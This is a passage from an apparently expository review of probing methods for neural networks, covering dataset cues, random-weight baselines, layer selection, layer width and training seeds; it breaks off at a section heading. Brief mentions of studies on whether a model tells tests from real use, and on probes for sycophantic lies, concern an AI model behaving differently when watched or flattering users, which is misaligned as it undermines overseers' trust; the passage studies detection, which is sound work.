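For parts of speech, BERT's lead over the random copy grew from 14 points to 35 after filtering. The probe on the random copy had relied heavily on memorized words, so its score fell far more when memorizing stopped helping. The random copy's score fell more than BERT's in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test sets largely explain why trained and random networks often score alike. Their results support this for parts of speech and names, but not for deciding whether two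 words are related, where the random copy stayed within 7 points of BERT after filtering.

Filtering leaves other cues in place. In a dataset that tests whether two expressions refer to the same thing, 78.3 per cent of the test labels were "no", so Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced its labels.

They also argue that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets, because the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe then depends on how many weights it has and not on the representation. But description length also includes the bits needed to encode the labels given the trained probe, and that number still differs between representations.

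### Keeping test words out of the training data

Instead of filtering the test set afterwards, a researcher can keep the test words out of the training data from the start, as the study of letter counting did, so that memorized answers don't help. Excluding words seen in training makes the test less natural, however. Filtering the Penn Treebank left only about 1,640 of 56,684 test words, so BERT's score of 84.3 per cent applies to those unusual words rather than to ordinary English text. New words can also share cues with old ones, such as an ending, so the researcher has to decide what the probe might have memorized and split the data accordingly. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models represent the authorship of a text, kept whole groups of texts from the same source out of training so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognizing a source.

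### Neighbouring words

A word's vector can also contain information about the words around it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured this by training probes to predict a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and were trained on 43,124 examples, with 8,282 possible answers.

From BERT's vectors, the probe correctly identified the next word 62.3 per cent of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2 per cent. Accuracy fell to 24.2 per cent for words two places away and 14.7 per cent for words three places away. On BERT's input vectors, which contain no context yet, the probe still identified neighbours with 6 to 12 per cent accuracy because some words often occur together. ELMo's best layer gave about 44 per cent for both the next and the previous word.

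These results suggest another way for a probe to tag parts of speech. If the vector for "plot" encodes that the previous word was "the", the probe can learn that words after "the" are often nouns, even if the network hasn't grouped nouns together. A probe might use only the identities of neighbouring words, a possibility Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis. They argue that researchers should rule it out before claiming that a network represents grammar.

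The usual baselines cannot rule out that a probe's accuracy comes partly from neighbouring words. Fixed word vectors carry no information about a word's neighbours in a given sentence, and control tasks assign labels that do not depend on those neighbours. A network with random weights does mix in neighbouring words, but a trained network may store them in a more usable form. The gaps that Ray Choudhury and Kalra found between BERT and a copy with random weights could therefore come partly from better access to neighbouring words.

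Kunz and Kuhlmann also suggest that this explains the well-known pattern that probes for parts of speech do best on early layers and probes for sentence structure do best on middle layers. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours were easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3, and words two places away at layer 6. This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether neighbouring words alone would let a probe reach the reported scores. One could test this directly by training a tagger on the identities of the word and its neighbours and comparing its accuracy with the probe's.

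Their experiments with small training sets show another effect of easy cues. When the task was to identify the grammatical relation between two words, probes did better on BERT's input vectors than on its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, but did better on the sixth layer with more. An informal look at the errors suggested that the probe on the input vectors learned simple relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun, probably because "the" is easier to recognize in those vectors.

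### Length, format and wording

Recent work on large language models often probes for properties of whole texts, such as whether a statement is true or what kind of reasoning a question requires. Researchers often take each class from a different source, and the sources differ in many ways besides the property being probed. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that perfectly separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks in the model Qwen3-14B, but the input format alone was enough to produce this result. The study recommends using tasks with the same format, number of answer options and vocabulary across classes, and removing the part of the activations that format can predict before probing the rest.

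*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguishes tests from real use. A probe that sees only formal benchmark questions labelled "test" and casual requests labelled "real use" can reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy from format alone. The study's paired design adds casual tests and formal real-use requests, so that format no longer predicts the label. The study also matched the lengths of the texts in the two original sets.

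When such pairing is impossible, a classifier trained only on the text can show how well the wording predicts the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs* (2026) studies probes that sort questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Random guessing would be 16.7 per cent accurate, but a classifier using weighted word counts reached 73 per cent. A probe with 75 per cent accuracy would therefore be far above chance but only two percentage points better than the word-count classifier.

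In other experiments, probes beat text classifiers by a wide margin. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79.1 per cent of the time, against about 62 per cent for three text classifiers. The standard error of the probes' accuracy is about 2.7 points, so the 17-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The probes must have used information that those three classifiers missed, though a stronger text classifier might have found it.

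### Comparing a probe with the best surface classifier

Braun (2026) developed this comparison in *Excess Separability* for a case where surface differences are especially troublesome. To detect whether a language model was trained on certain texts, a researcher trains a probe to separate them from texts the model was not trained on. The probe may succeed because the model's representations reflect its training on the first set, or because the texts themselves differ between the two sets.

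Braun's surface classifier uses averaged input vectors, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that another language model assigns to the text. It doesn't use the activations that the model's layers compute. On WikiMIA, a dataset of older and newer Wikipedia texts, it reached about 0.86 accuracy, so a high probe score there is not evidence of familiarity. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a large text collection, it scored 0.49 to 0.52, which is chance level.

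Excess separability, the probe's accuracy minus the surface classifier's, was often a misleading correction in Braun's simulations. In simulated data without any familiarity, a test based on the largest excess across layers gave false alarms 3 per cent of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 98.8 per cent of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier harder to train on the same number of examples. Its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, so the excess grew even though the probe had not improved.

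Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes from layer to layer, using layer weights w that sum to zero. Any baseline that is the same at every layer then cancels:

Σ w × (probe accuracy − surface accuracy) = Σ w × probe accuracy.

However, a probe's ability to detect surface differences also varies by layer, by as much as 29.1 points on WikiMIA. Braun therefore estimates this variation by splitting the unfamiliar texts into two groups that differ on the surface, and subtracts it. But the estimate has sampling error. In a model deliberately trained on test questions, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and was no longer significant, once Braun accounted for this error. A baseline should be strong enough to detect obvious cues, and the comparison should account for the baseline's own error.

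### Holding out whole types of error

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, replaced an earlier answer in multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong one and trained a linear probe to detect the change from the model's activations. Their dataset had 1,400 versions of 500 problems and five types of error, such as adding 1 to the correct answer or giving the wrong unit. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random faulty example above a random correct one, was above 0.98 at the best layer in all five model set-ups.

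One check kept all versions of a problem together in either the training set or the test set. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probe did not depend on recognizing particular problems. Another check trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 1.00, with the lowest values for answers off by 1. A probe that had learned a separate signature for each type of error should have failed this test.

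But the types of error may share surface cues. A probe that averaged the input vectors of all the words had an AUROC of about 0.91 before any layer had processed the text. Goel and colleagues argue that the model must compute the signal, because the input vector of the last word alone gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If every prompt ends with the same word, however, that vector is always the same, and later layers could copy information about earlier words into the last position. Goel and colleagues also pooled the clean examples across the splits, so the probe may have been trained on some of the clean examples in the test set. The experiment shows that the probe transfers between types of error, but a surface classifier trained on the same four types might do so as well.

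### Truthfulness probes on new datasets

Garg ran a check of this kind on the Llama-2 probes from a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who had trained them to separate true statements from false ones. Garg trained a wording-only classifier on the same data and tested it, without retraining, on the same new dataset as the probes. When the training data were number comparisons and the test data were statements about Spanish translations, the wording-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.49, while the probes on both the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models reached 0.97, so the wording of the number comparisons cannot explain the probes' success.

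The result was very different for transfer between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Swapping the adjective reverses which number pairs make a true statement, so a classifier that has learned the pairs gets every answer wrong. The wording-only accuracy was therefore 0.00. The probe scored 0.07 on the smaller model, which suggests it had largely learned the same cue. On the larger model it scored 0.55, barely better than guessing but far better than wording alone.

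A dataset that mixes several tasks can hide this kind of failure. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined hallucination detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of question answering, summaries and texts written from structured data. A hallucination here is output that the supplied text does not support. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of the texts from structured data, 52 per cent of the answers and 46 per cent of the summaries.

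A rule that predicted hallucinations in every text from structured data and in no others had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 or 0.75 for the leading detector, ReDeEP, depending on the version. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations. A linear probe for hallucinations scored 0.80 on all the tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each one, where knowing the task does not help. Its score fell to 0.51 when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on another dataset, SQuAD.

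Other studies also found poor transfer, but not in every case. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes for truthfulness generally fail on new tasks, and that probes for different tasks can have very different weights. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

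Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for correct answers on three datasets. Probes on a Llama model beat a baseline of always giving the more common label by an average of 18.9 points on the training dataset and 15.2 points on the others. Of the other two models, Gemma had the larger lead on the training dataset, but its probes did worse than the baseline on average on new datasets.

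*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies the user asked for. In the usual data, true statements are also the ones a user expects. The study broke this link by telling the model to play a dishonest person, which makes false statements the expected ones. A probe trained on all the data types did well on all of them. This result is compatible with a truth signal that works across domains, but a probe trained on a narrow dataset may not find it.

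The study also found that the similarity of two probes' weights predicted transfer when the similarity measure accounted for how the activations vary. A plain comparison of weights doesn't account for this variation, so it can make two probes look unrelated even if they usually give the same answers.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes across 40 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It found that accuracy was related to how similar the datasets were in sentence length and vocabulary, but concluded that this similarity does not account for the probes' success. One successful transfer between similar datasets is therefore weaker evidence than success on data with different wording.

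### Choosing the best layer after seeing the results

Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the highest score. Choosing the layer on the same test data inflates that score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, every layer has a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and the test has 1,000 items. Each measured score varies around 90 per cent with a standard error of 0.95 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 2.07 standard errors too high on average, so the researcher would report about 92 per cent.

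Neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, which reduces the inflation. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation would be about half as large, or 1 point. With only 100 test items, it would be about 3 points. Models with more layers also give the researcher more chances of a lucky score, which biases comparisons between models of different depths.

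*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the layer with the highest AUROC averaged over three random seeds. Averaging reduces random variation from training, but if the runs share the same test items, it does not remove the effect of which items were sampled. On one dataset the scores were at least 0.997, too close to 1 for choosing the best layer to matter much. On TruthfulQA they were 0.904 to 0.925, so that choice could inflate them more.

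Which layer is best can also be uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, Goel and colleagues list layer 22 as the best in one analysis (AUROC 0.994) and layer 26 in another (0.995). Such small differences cannot show where in the network the information is easiest to extract.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and use the test data once. With cross-validation, the researcher has to repeat the choice inside each training portion. A researcher can also fix the layer in advance, as in *Represented but misread*, which compares models at two-thirds of their depth. A third option is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and check whether the highest accuracy with the real labels exceeds the highest accuracies with shuffled ones.

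The same problem affects every other setting that a researcher tunes. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B on the Dolly dataset. The AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly, but 0.50, no better than chance, with settings tuned for RAGTruth. In *Grounding Probes*, reducing the activations to 512 dimensions at first seemed necessary based on the test scores, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the training data to choose how strongly to penalize large weights.

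A probe can also score lower on a task when its layer was chosen for a different purpose. Dubanowska and colleagues tested transfer between tasks using the layer that scored best on RAGTruth as a whole, and a probe can raise that score by recognizing the task. In those tests, a linear probe trained and tested on question answering scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 in the main results. Some of the poor transfer may therefore come from the choice of layer.

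## How the model's width, weights and training run change the result

Comparing two networks by probe accuracy can mislead even when the probing dataset is well chosen and the layer is fixed in advance, because the scores depend on more than what the networks have learned. One network may have wider layers, which give the probe more input features. Part of each score may come from the network's architecture and would remain if its weights were random. Retraining the same network from a different random initialization can also change the score.

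### Wider layers make stronger probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has 513 parameters on a layer of 512 activations and 4,097 on a layer of 4,096. In 1965 Thomas Cover showed how much the extra parameters can do by counting the ways of dividing p points into two classes that a linear rule in d dimensions can reproduce exactly.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines his argument, which adds one point at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points that a linear rule can reproduce. If a suitable boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so it can have either label. Otherwise only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

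C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1),

where C(p, d) is the number of labellings that a linear rule can reproduce. The solution is

C(p, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1].

A linear rule can reproduce all 2ᵖ labellings when p is at most d, and exactly half of them when p is 2d.

These boundaries pass through the origin, and a constant term adds one dimension, so a probe with two activations and a constant has d = 3. If each activation is either high or low, there are four possible points and 16 ways to label them. The probe can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of these labelings. The two it cannot reproduce are "exactly one activation is high" and "both activations are high or both are low".

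For a layer of 4,096 activations, a linear probe without a bias term can fit any labelling of up to 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192 points. That share falls sharply around 8,192 points, from about 98 per cent at 8,000 to about 1 per cent at 8,400, according to an approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled words and compares this layer with a narrower one of 512 activations. A probe on the wide layer can fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random, while a probe on the narrow layer can perfectly fit almost no random labelling. Perfect training accuracy on the wide layer is therefore no evidence that the network represents the property.

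The effect on held-out accuracy is harder to predict. If each word has a fixed vector and the test reuses the training words, a linear probe could learn random yes-or-no labels for 4,096 words and get them all right in the test. On new words, the extra weights may only cause overfitting, as they did when Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on BERT with few examples.

Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no set of d or fewer points is linearly dependent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that this assumption usually fails for real data, which tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. They prove that the number of separable labellings is then smaller. If a layer's 4,096 activations always lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, the halfway point comes at 600 examples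 rather than 8,192.

However, activations rarely stay exactly within such a subspace, and Cover's count does not depend on how far they deviate from it. A probe with unrestricted weights can exploit very small variations by giving them very large weights. Penalizing large weights limits this, so the advantage of a wide layer depends partly on how the researcher trains the probe.

Differences in width may affect current comparisons of language models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* covers 25 models and 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the datasets with the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0 per cent with Qwen3-14B, and the number of parameters was the best predictor of success. But Pythia-14m has 128 activations per layer and Qwen3-14B has 5,120, so the probe on the larger model had forty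 times as many inputs. The higher success rate could come from those extra inputs or from a better representation of grammar. Comparing each model with an untrained network of the same shape would help, because both would give the probe the same number of inputs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained recurrent networks with random-weight networks to study what different kinds of training teach. The training tasks were predicting words, translating from English to German, predicting the next sentence from the current one, and reproducing the input. Zhang and Bowman then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on both the trained and the random-weight networks.

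The two probing tasks were part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank and supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 labels that describe how it combines with the words around it. The table compares the better recurrent layer of the untrained network with that of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

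| Task | Share of labelled sentences used | Most common tag per word (%) | Untrained network (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

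When the probing classifier was trained on all the labelled data, training the network first raised part-of-speech accuracy by only 3.2 points. With 1 per cent of the data, the increase was 20.3 points, and the untrained network did worse than the simple baseline. The amount of data could even change which network scored higher. A network with an attention mechanism, trained to reproduce 63 million sentences, scored lower than the untrained network when the classifier had all the data, at 91.8 per cent, but higher when it had 1 per cent of the data, at 80.1.

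Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector. The untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage in tagging must come from something other than the identity of neighbouring words.

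A possible concern with BERT is the opposite, that training could have made neighbouring words easier to recover. But the test covered only about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the collection. Words such as "the" and "of" are far more frequent, so the test left out some of the neighbours that are most informative about a word's part of speech.

The first layer of a trained translation network is better for tagging than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order with random weights, where the layers scored 93.7 and 90.5 per cent, so the network's design can produce this order without training.

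The gap in probing accuracy between trained and untrained networks is sometimes larger. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports significantly lower average accuracy with random weights than with trained ones across 247 tasks about the forms of words.

### Why random weights keep so much of the input

Multiplying a layer's input by a random matrix is almost certainly reversible if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. Replacing negative outputs with zero discards some information, but in a wide layer other outputs usually preserve it. The random nonlinear outputs also give a linear probe new functions of the input to combine. Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they keep a random recurrent network fixed and train only a simple classifier on its activations.

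Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a classical result to show how far this can go. Suppose that k factors, such as the positions of objects in an image, determine what a researcher wants to decode. Suppose also that each factor is a weighted average of random functions of the input, taken over all the functions that a random layer might contain. A layer with d random features contains a sample of d such functions. Averaging over the sample approximates the full average, with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. A linear readout with a total squared error of at most ε therefore exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

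d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

K is the largest value that a random function can take, and R measures how complicated the factors are as combinations of these functions. For two factors with K = 1 and R = 2, a set of 800 random features is enough for an error of 0.1 with 90 per cent probability.

A linear probe can decode any sufficiently simple factor from an untrained network that is wide enough. But this result shows only that good probe weights exist, not how many labelled examples a probe needs to find them. Probes on Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks needed more examples than probes on trained ones.

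### Linear world models and reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a linear probe can reach high accuracy on two very different kinds of representation. The probed factors may account for most of the variation in the activations, or they may be a small part of a much richer set of features, most of which the probe does not use.

They call the first kind a linear world model. In this definition, the network's activations for an input x are

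f(x) = Az(x) + c + u(x),

where z(x) holds the factors, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A is a matrix of weights, c is a constant and u(x) is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The average squared length of u(x) must be no more than σ² times the sum of the squared weights in A. A small σ² means that the factors explain nearly all the variance.

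An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations. Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear model predicts the activations from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Az(x) − c‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖² = V_z / (V_z + V_u).

V_z is the variance in the activations that the factors explain linearly, and V_u is the remaining variance. If two activations copy two factors exactly and 98 others have the same variance but are unrelated to the factors, the forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 2/100, or 0.02.

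The reverse R² also has an upper limit, because two factors cannot explain more variance than the two directions in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report what share of this maximum the factors reach. They also check whether the factors line up with the directions of greatest variance and whether a probe still works when conditions change.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation with two random factors. They passed the factors through a fixed set of 256 cosine functions, fed the results to a small network, and varied the network's width from 4 to 1,024. With random weights, the forward R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100. The reverse R² levelled off near 0.2, although in theory it should fall towards zero as unrelated variation grows. They attribute this difference to the finite width of the networks. The input may also explain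 it, since the factors already accounted for 24.5 per cent of the variance in the cosine functions.

They also trained networks to report the factors. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 both with and without a penalty on large weights, but reverse R² was 0.9935 with the penalty and 0.7841 without it. Reading a factor from activations that barely vary takes large weights, so training with the penalty tends to increase the factors' share of the variance. Probe accuracy was the same for both networks and could not reveal this difference.

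### Results on pretrained vision models

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated scenes with four people and two animals, drawn in two visual styles, and tried to decode the 12 coordinates of their positions from several networks. These included three sizes of DINOv3, which is trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with text.

| Network | Activations | Forward R², trained | Forward R², random | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², random |
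|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3, base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3, large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.024 |
| CLIP | 768 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.174 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

In the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose with size much faster in the random networks than in the trained ones, so the benefit of training shrank from 0.41 to 0.17. Random CLIP scored well below random DINOv3 with the same number of activations, so width is not the whole explanation. In ResNet-50, the positions were slightly easier to decode before training than after. Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their overall counts because its random version kept untrained normalization settings.

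The reverse R² distinguished trained from random networks much more clearly, and was at least seven times higher in the trained version of each of the four transformers. But the positions accounted for only about a third of the available maximum. Trained DINOv3 therefore scored well above a random network but was far from a linear world model of these positions.

The untrained baseline's score depended on the penalty applied to the probe's weights. The untrained base-size DINOv3 scored 0.33 in an earlier analysis with a fixed penalty, but 0.66 when the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation. Untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance than trained ones, so a probe needed larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty kept its weights too small.

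Another control was a linear probe on the raw pixels, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32. Its forward R² was 0.995, higher than on any of the networks. The reverse R² for the pixels was 0.166, or 42 per cent of its ceiling, compared with 31 per cent for the trained base-size DINOv3. So neither a high forward score nor a fairly high reverse score shows that a network has learned anything about position in these scenes.

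On simpler images, the random network sometimes scored higher on the reverse measure. In dSprites, a dataset of single white shapes on a black background, trained DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.42, against 0.16 for the random network, but a reverse R² of 0.09, against 0.61. The random network's activations varied mainly in about two directions, and much of that variation followed simple features of the image. Across three benchmarks and two networks, encoding the factors as numbers in a different way changed whether the trained or random weights scored higher in two of the six comparisons.

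On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, the trained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling and the random ones 7 to 11 per cent.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a low reverse score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen factors. A network may still represent a factor accurately along a curve, or in directions with little variance. A language model has to represent many properties, so parts of speech could take up a small share of the variance and still be easy to read and important to its predictions.

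Reverse predictivity also depends on the network's internal coordinates. An invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the forward R² unchanged, but it can enlarge or shrink the unrelated directions and so move the reverse R² almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Reverse R² describes how a network distributes its variance, which may affect how well a probe works under new conditions, but it is not a better measure of quality.

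### Randomizing everything but one property

Training changes many properties of the weights at once, so comparing a trained network with a random one does not show which change produced the gap between them. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) started from random weights and copied over one property of the trained weights at a time. They measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output in 13 image networks.

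Trained layers preserved less of their input than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The average difference in R² ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. This makes sense because a classifier can discard details that do not help it recognize objects. The loss of these details is another reason random networks can do surprisingly well in probing experiments.

Two of the copied properties come from the singular value decomposition, which describes a weight matrix as a set of directions and how much it stretches each one. Copying the trained directions raised recovery of the input in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the trained stretch amounts lowered recovery in all 13, and so did matching how often each unit was active.

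These effects can cancel each other out. In ResNet-50, the average difference between trained and random layers was only −0.003, but copying the directions alone raised R² by 0.035, while copying the stretching lowered it by 0.021 and matching the activity lowered it by 0.022. A researcher who saw only the average difference might conclude that training had hardly changed these layers.

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how well inputs, not labels, could be recovered, and no single property explained the gap in every network. Their results therefore do not show which property makes parts of speech or other labels easier to decode. The same method could test this by training a label probe on each partly random network.

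### What an untrained baseline controls for

A researcher can train the same kind of probe on the same examples using a network with the same design, width and connections but random weights. The probe's accuracy on this network cannot come from the network's training. This baseline therefore accounts for much of what the probe can learn by itself, for cues in the probing dataset that survive random processing, and for patterns between layers that come from the design.

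The difference in probe accuracy between a trained and an untrained model reflects the effect of training as a whole, not specifically of learning the property. Training may make the length of a text or the wording of a question easier to read from the activations, and a probe that relies on such a cue will then beat the untrained baseline. Training also changes the scale of the activations and the number of directions in which they vary, and either change can help or hinder a probe.

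The size of the gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks is also hard to interpret. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech tests, the gap was 3 points or 20, depending on the number of labelled sentences. The gap also depends on which weights the researcher randomizes. In the ELMo comparison, the untrained network kept trained word vectors, so the baseline already contained some of what training had contributed. Researchers could remove the most avoidable of these problems by reporting the gap at several dataset sizes and tuning the weight penalty separately for each network.

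### Training the same network again

A network's final weights depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Researchers control these numbers with a seed. If they have only one trained network for each design, they cannot tell whether a difference in probing accuracy comes from the design or the seed.

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between runs of the same design with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one run of design A and one run of design B has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even with an unlimited test set. Averaging ten runs of each design reduces the standard error to about 0.45 points. McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks, so a significant result shows that those networks differ but not that the difference comes from their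 designs.

*PolyPythias* examines how much probing results vary between training seeds. The researchers trained Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They probed the models for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, names and sentiment. Scores and code lengths followed similar paths during training across seeds, and scores rose with model size.

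The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, in which the training loss spiked and performance on standard tests dropped. A researcher who had only one of those runs could have mistaken the training failure for an effect of the model's size. The other runs also differed more than you would expect from their average scores. On multiple-choice questions, models that differed only in their seed agreed moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

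Other work found larger effects of the seed on some measures. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. One test used them to build systems that identify whom a pronoun refers to, then measured the systems' gender bias. The average bias score was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between versions of BERT, about twice the 0.05 expected if the version made no difference. This shows that one version of BERT can be unrepresentative in a specific respect, although the test was not a probing experiment.

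*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) finds that an invertible neural network can translate fairly well between the activations of the 25 BERTs in every layer. If the translation is nonlinear, a property that a linear probe can read in one copy may need a nonlinear probe in another, so copies that are similar in this sense may still differ in probing accuracy.

Probe accuracy can vary between training runs of the original model and, separately, between training runs of the probe. Voita and Titov found that variation between probe runs could reverse the order of two ELMo layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports syntax probes trained with three seeds on each of seven current models. Their accuracy was 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5 per cent on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, and 62.5 per cent every time on one Llama model. All the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a very small test set.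 Retraining the probe takes little compute, but it cannot show what would happen if someone trained Gemma again.

### When the most accurate model is the wrong one

In most probing experiments, researchers can't check whether the comparison picked the best representation, because they don't know which one is best. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, created a case with a known answer. They were studying a method for deciding which vision network represents objects most like people do.

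The method uses about 4.5 million human judgments. In each, a person saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. To predict these choices, researchers multiply a network's final activations by a matrix of adjustable weights, then calculate how similar each pair of photographs is. They predict that the person chose the photograph outside the most similar pair. Researchers also call this linear probing, although it fits similarities instead of labels.

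Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to the human judgments and adjusted each to be as inconsistent as people are. They then used one network to generate artificial judgments, fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch, and checked which best predicted judgments about new photographs. If the method worked, the network that generated the data should have predicted best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using every network in turn as the generator.

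With a few thousand judgments, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. With 100,000 judgments it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic, because a version of CLIP often ranked first when another network had generated the data.

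Avitan and Golan found that giving networks the same width did not improve recovery. A network with more activations has a larger matrix to adjust, so they reduced every network to its 500 main directions of variation, which made the matrices the same size. This removes one unfair advantage, but networks of equal width can still differ in how easily a linear map can fit their activations to data from another source.

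In a regression analysis, networks were harder to identify if fitting them to the human judgments had greatly changed which photographs they treated as similar. They were also harder to identify if their fitted activations varied in many directions.

Adding ten more networks lowered recovery to about 70 per cent. Identifying only the generator's general architecture was not much easier. In the larger set, the winning network had the same architecture type as the generator only 70.3 per cent of the time, although there were just two types, convolutional networks and transformers.

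These percentages apply to one task and one set of networks. The matrix is also far more flexible than most probes. For 1,000 activations, it has a million weights, while a linear part-of-speech probe with 45 tags has about 45,000. Ordinary probing comparisons may therefore be more reliable, but the experiment shows that neither millions of observations nor testing on new items guarantees the right ranking.

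Less flexible matrices made the generating network easier to identify but predicted the human judgments less well. A researcher who chooses the probe only for its accuracy will tend to choose one that hides the differences between networks. Before relying on an ordinary probing comparison, a researcher could test it with the same kind of simulation, by generating labels from a probe on one layer, training new probes on every layer, and counting how often the original layer ranks first.

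## How the data the model was trained on changes the result

Published models usually differ in both architecture and training data. If a probe scores higher on one published model than on another, a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which difference is responsible, even if the layers are equally wide and the scores are averaged over several seeds. Belinkov notes that some researchers had therefore drawn conclusions only about the particular trained models they compared, not about architectures in general.

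### Separating architecture from data

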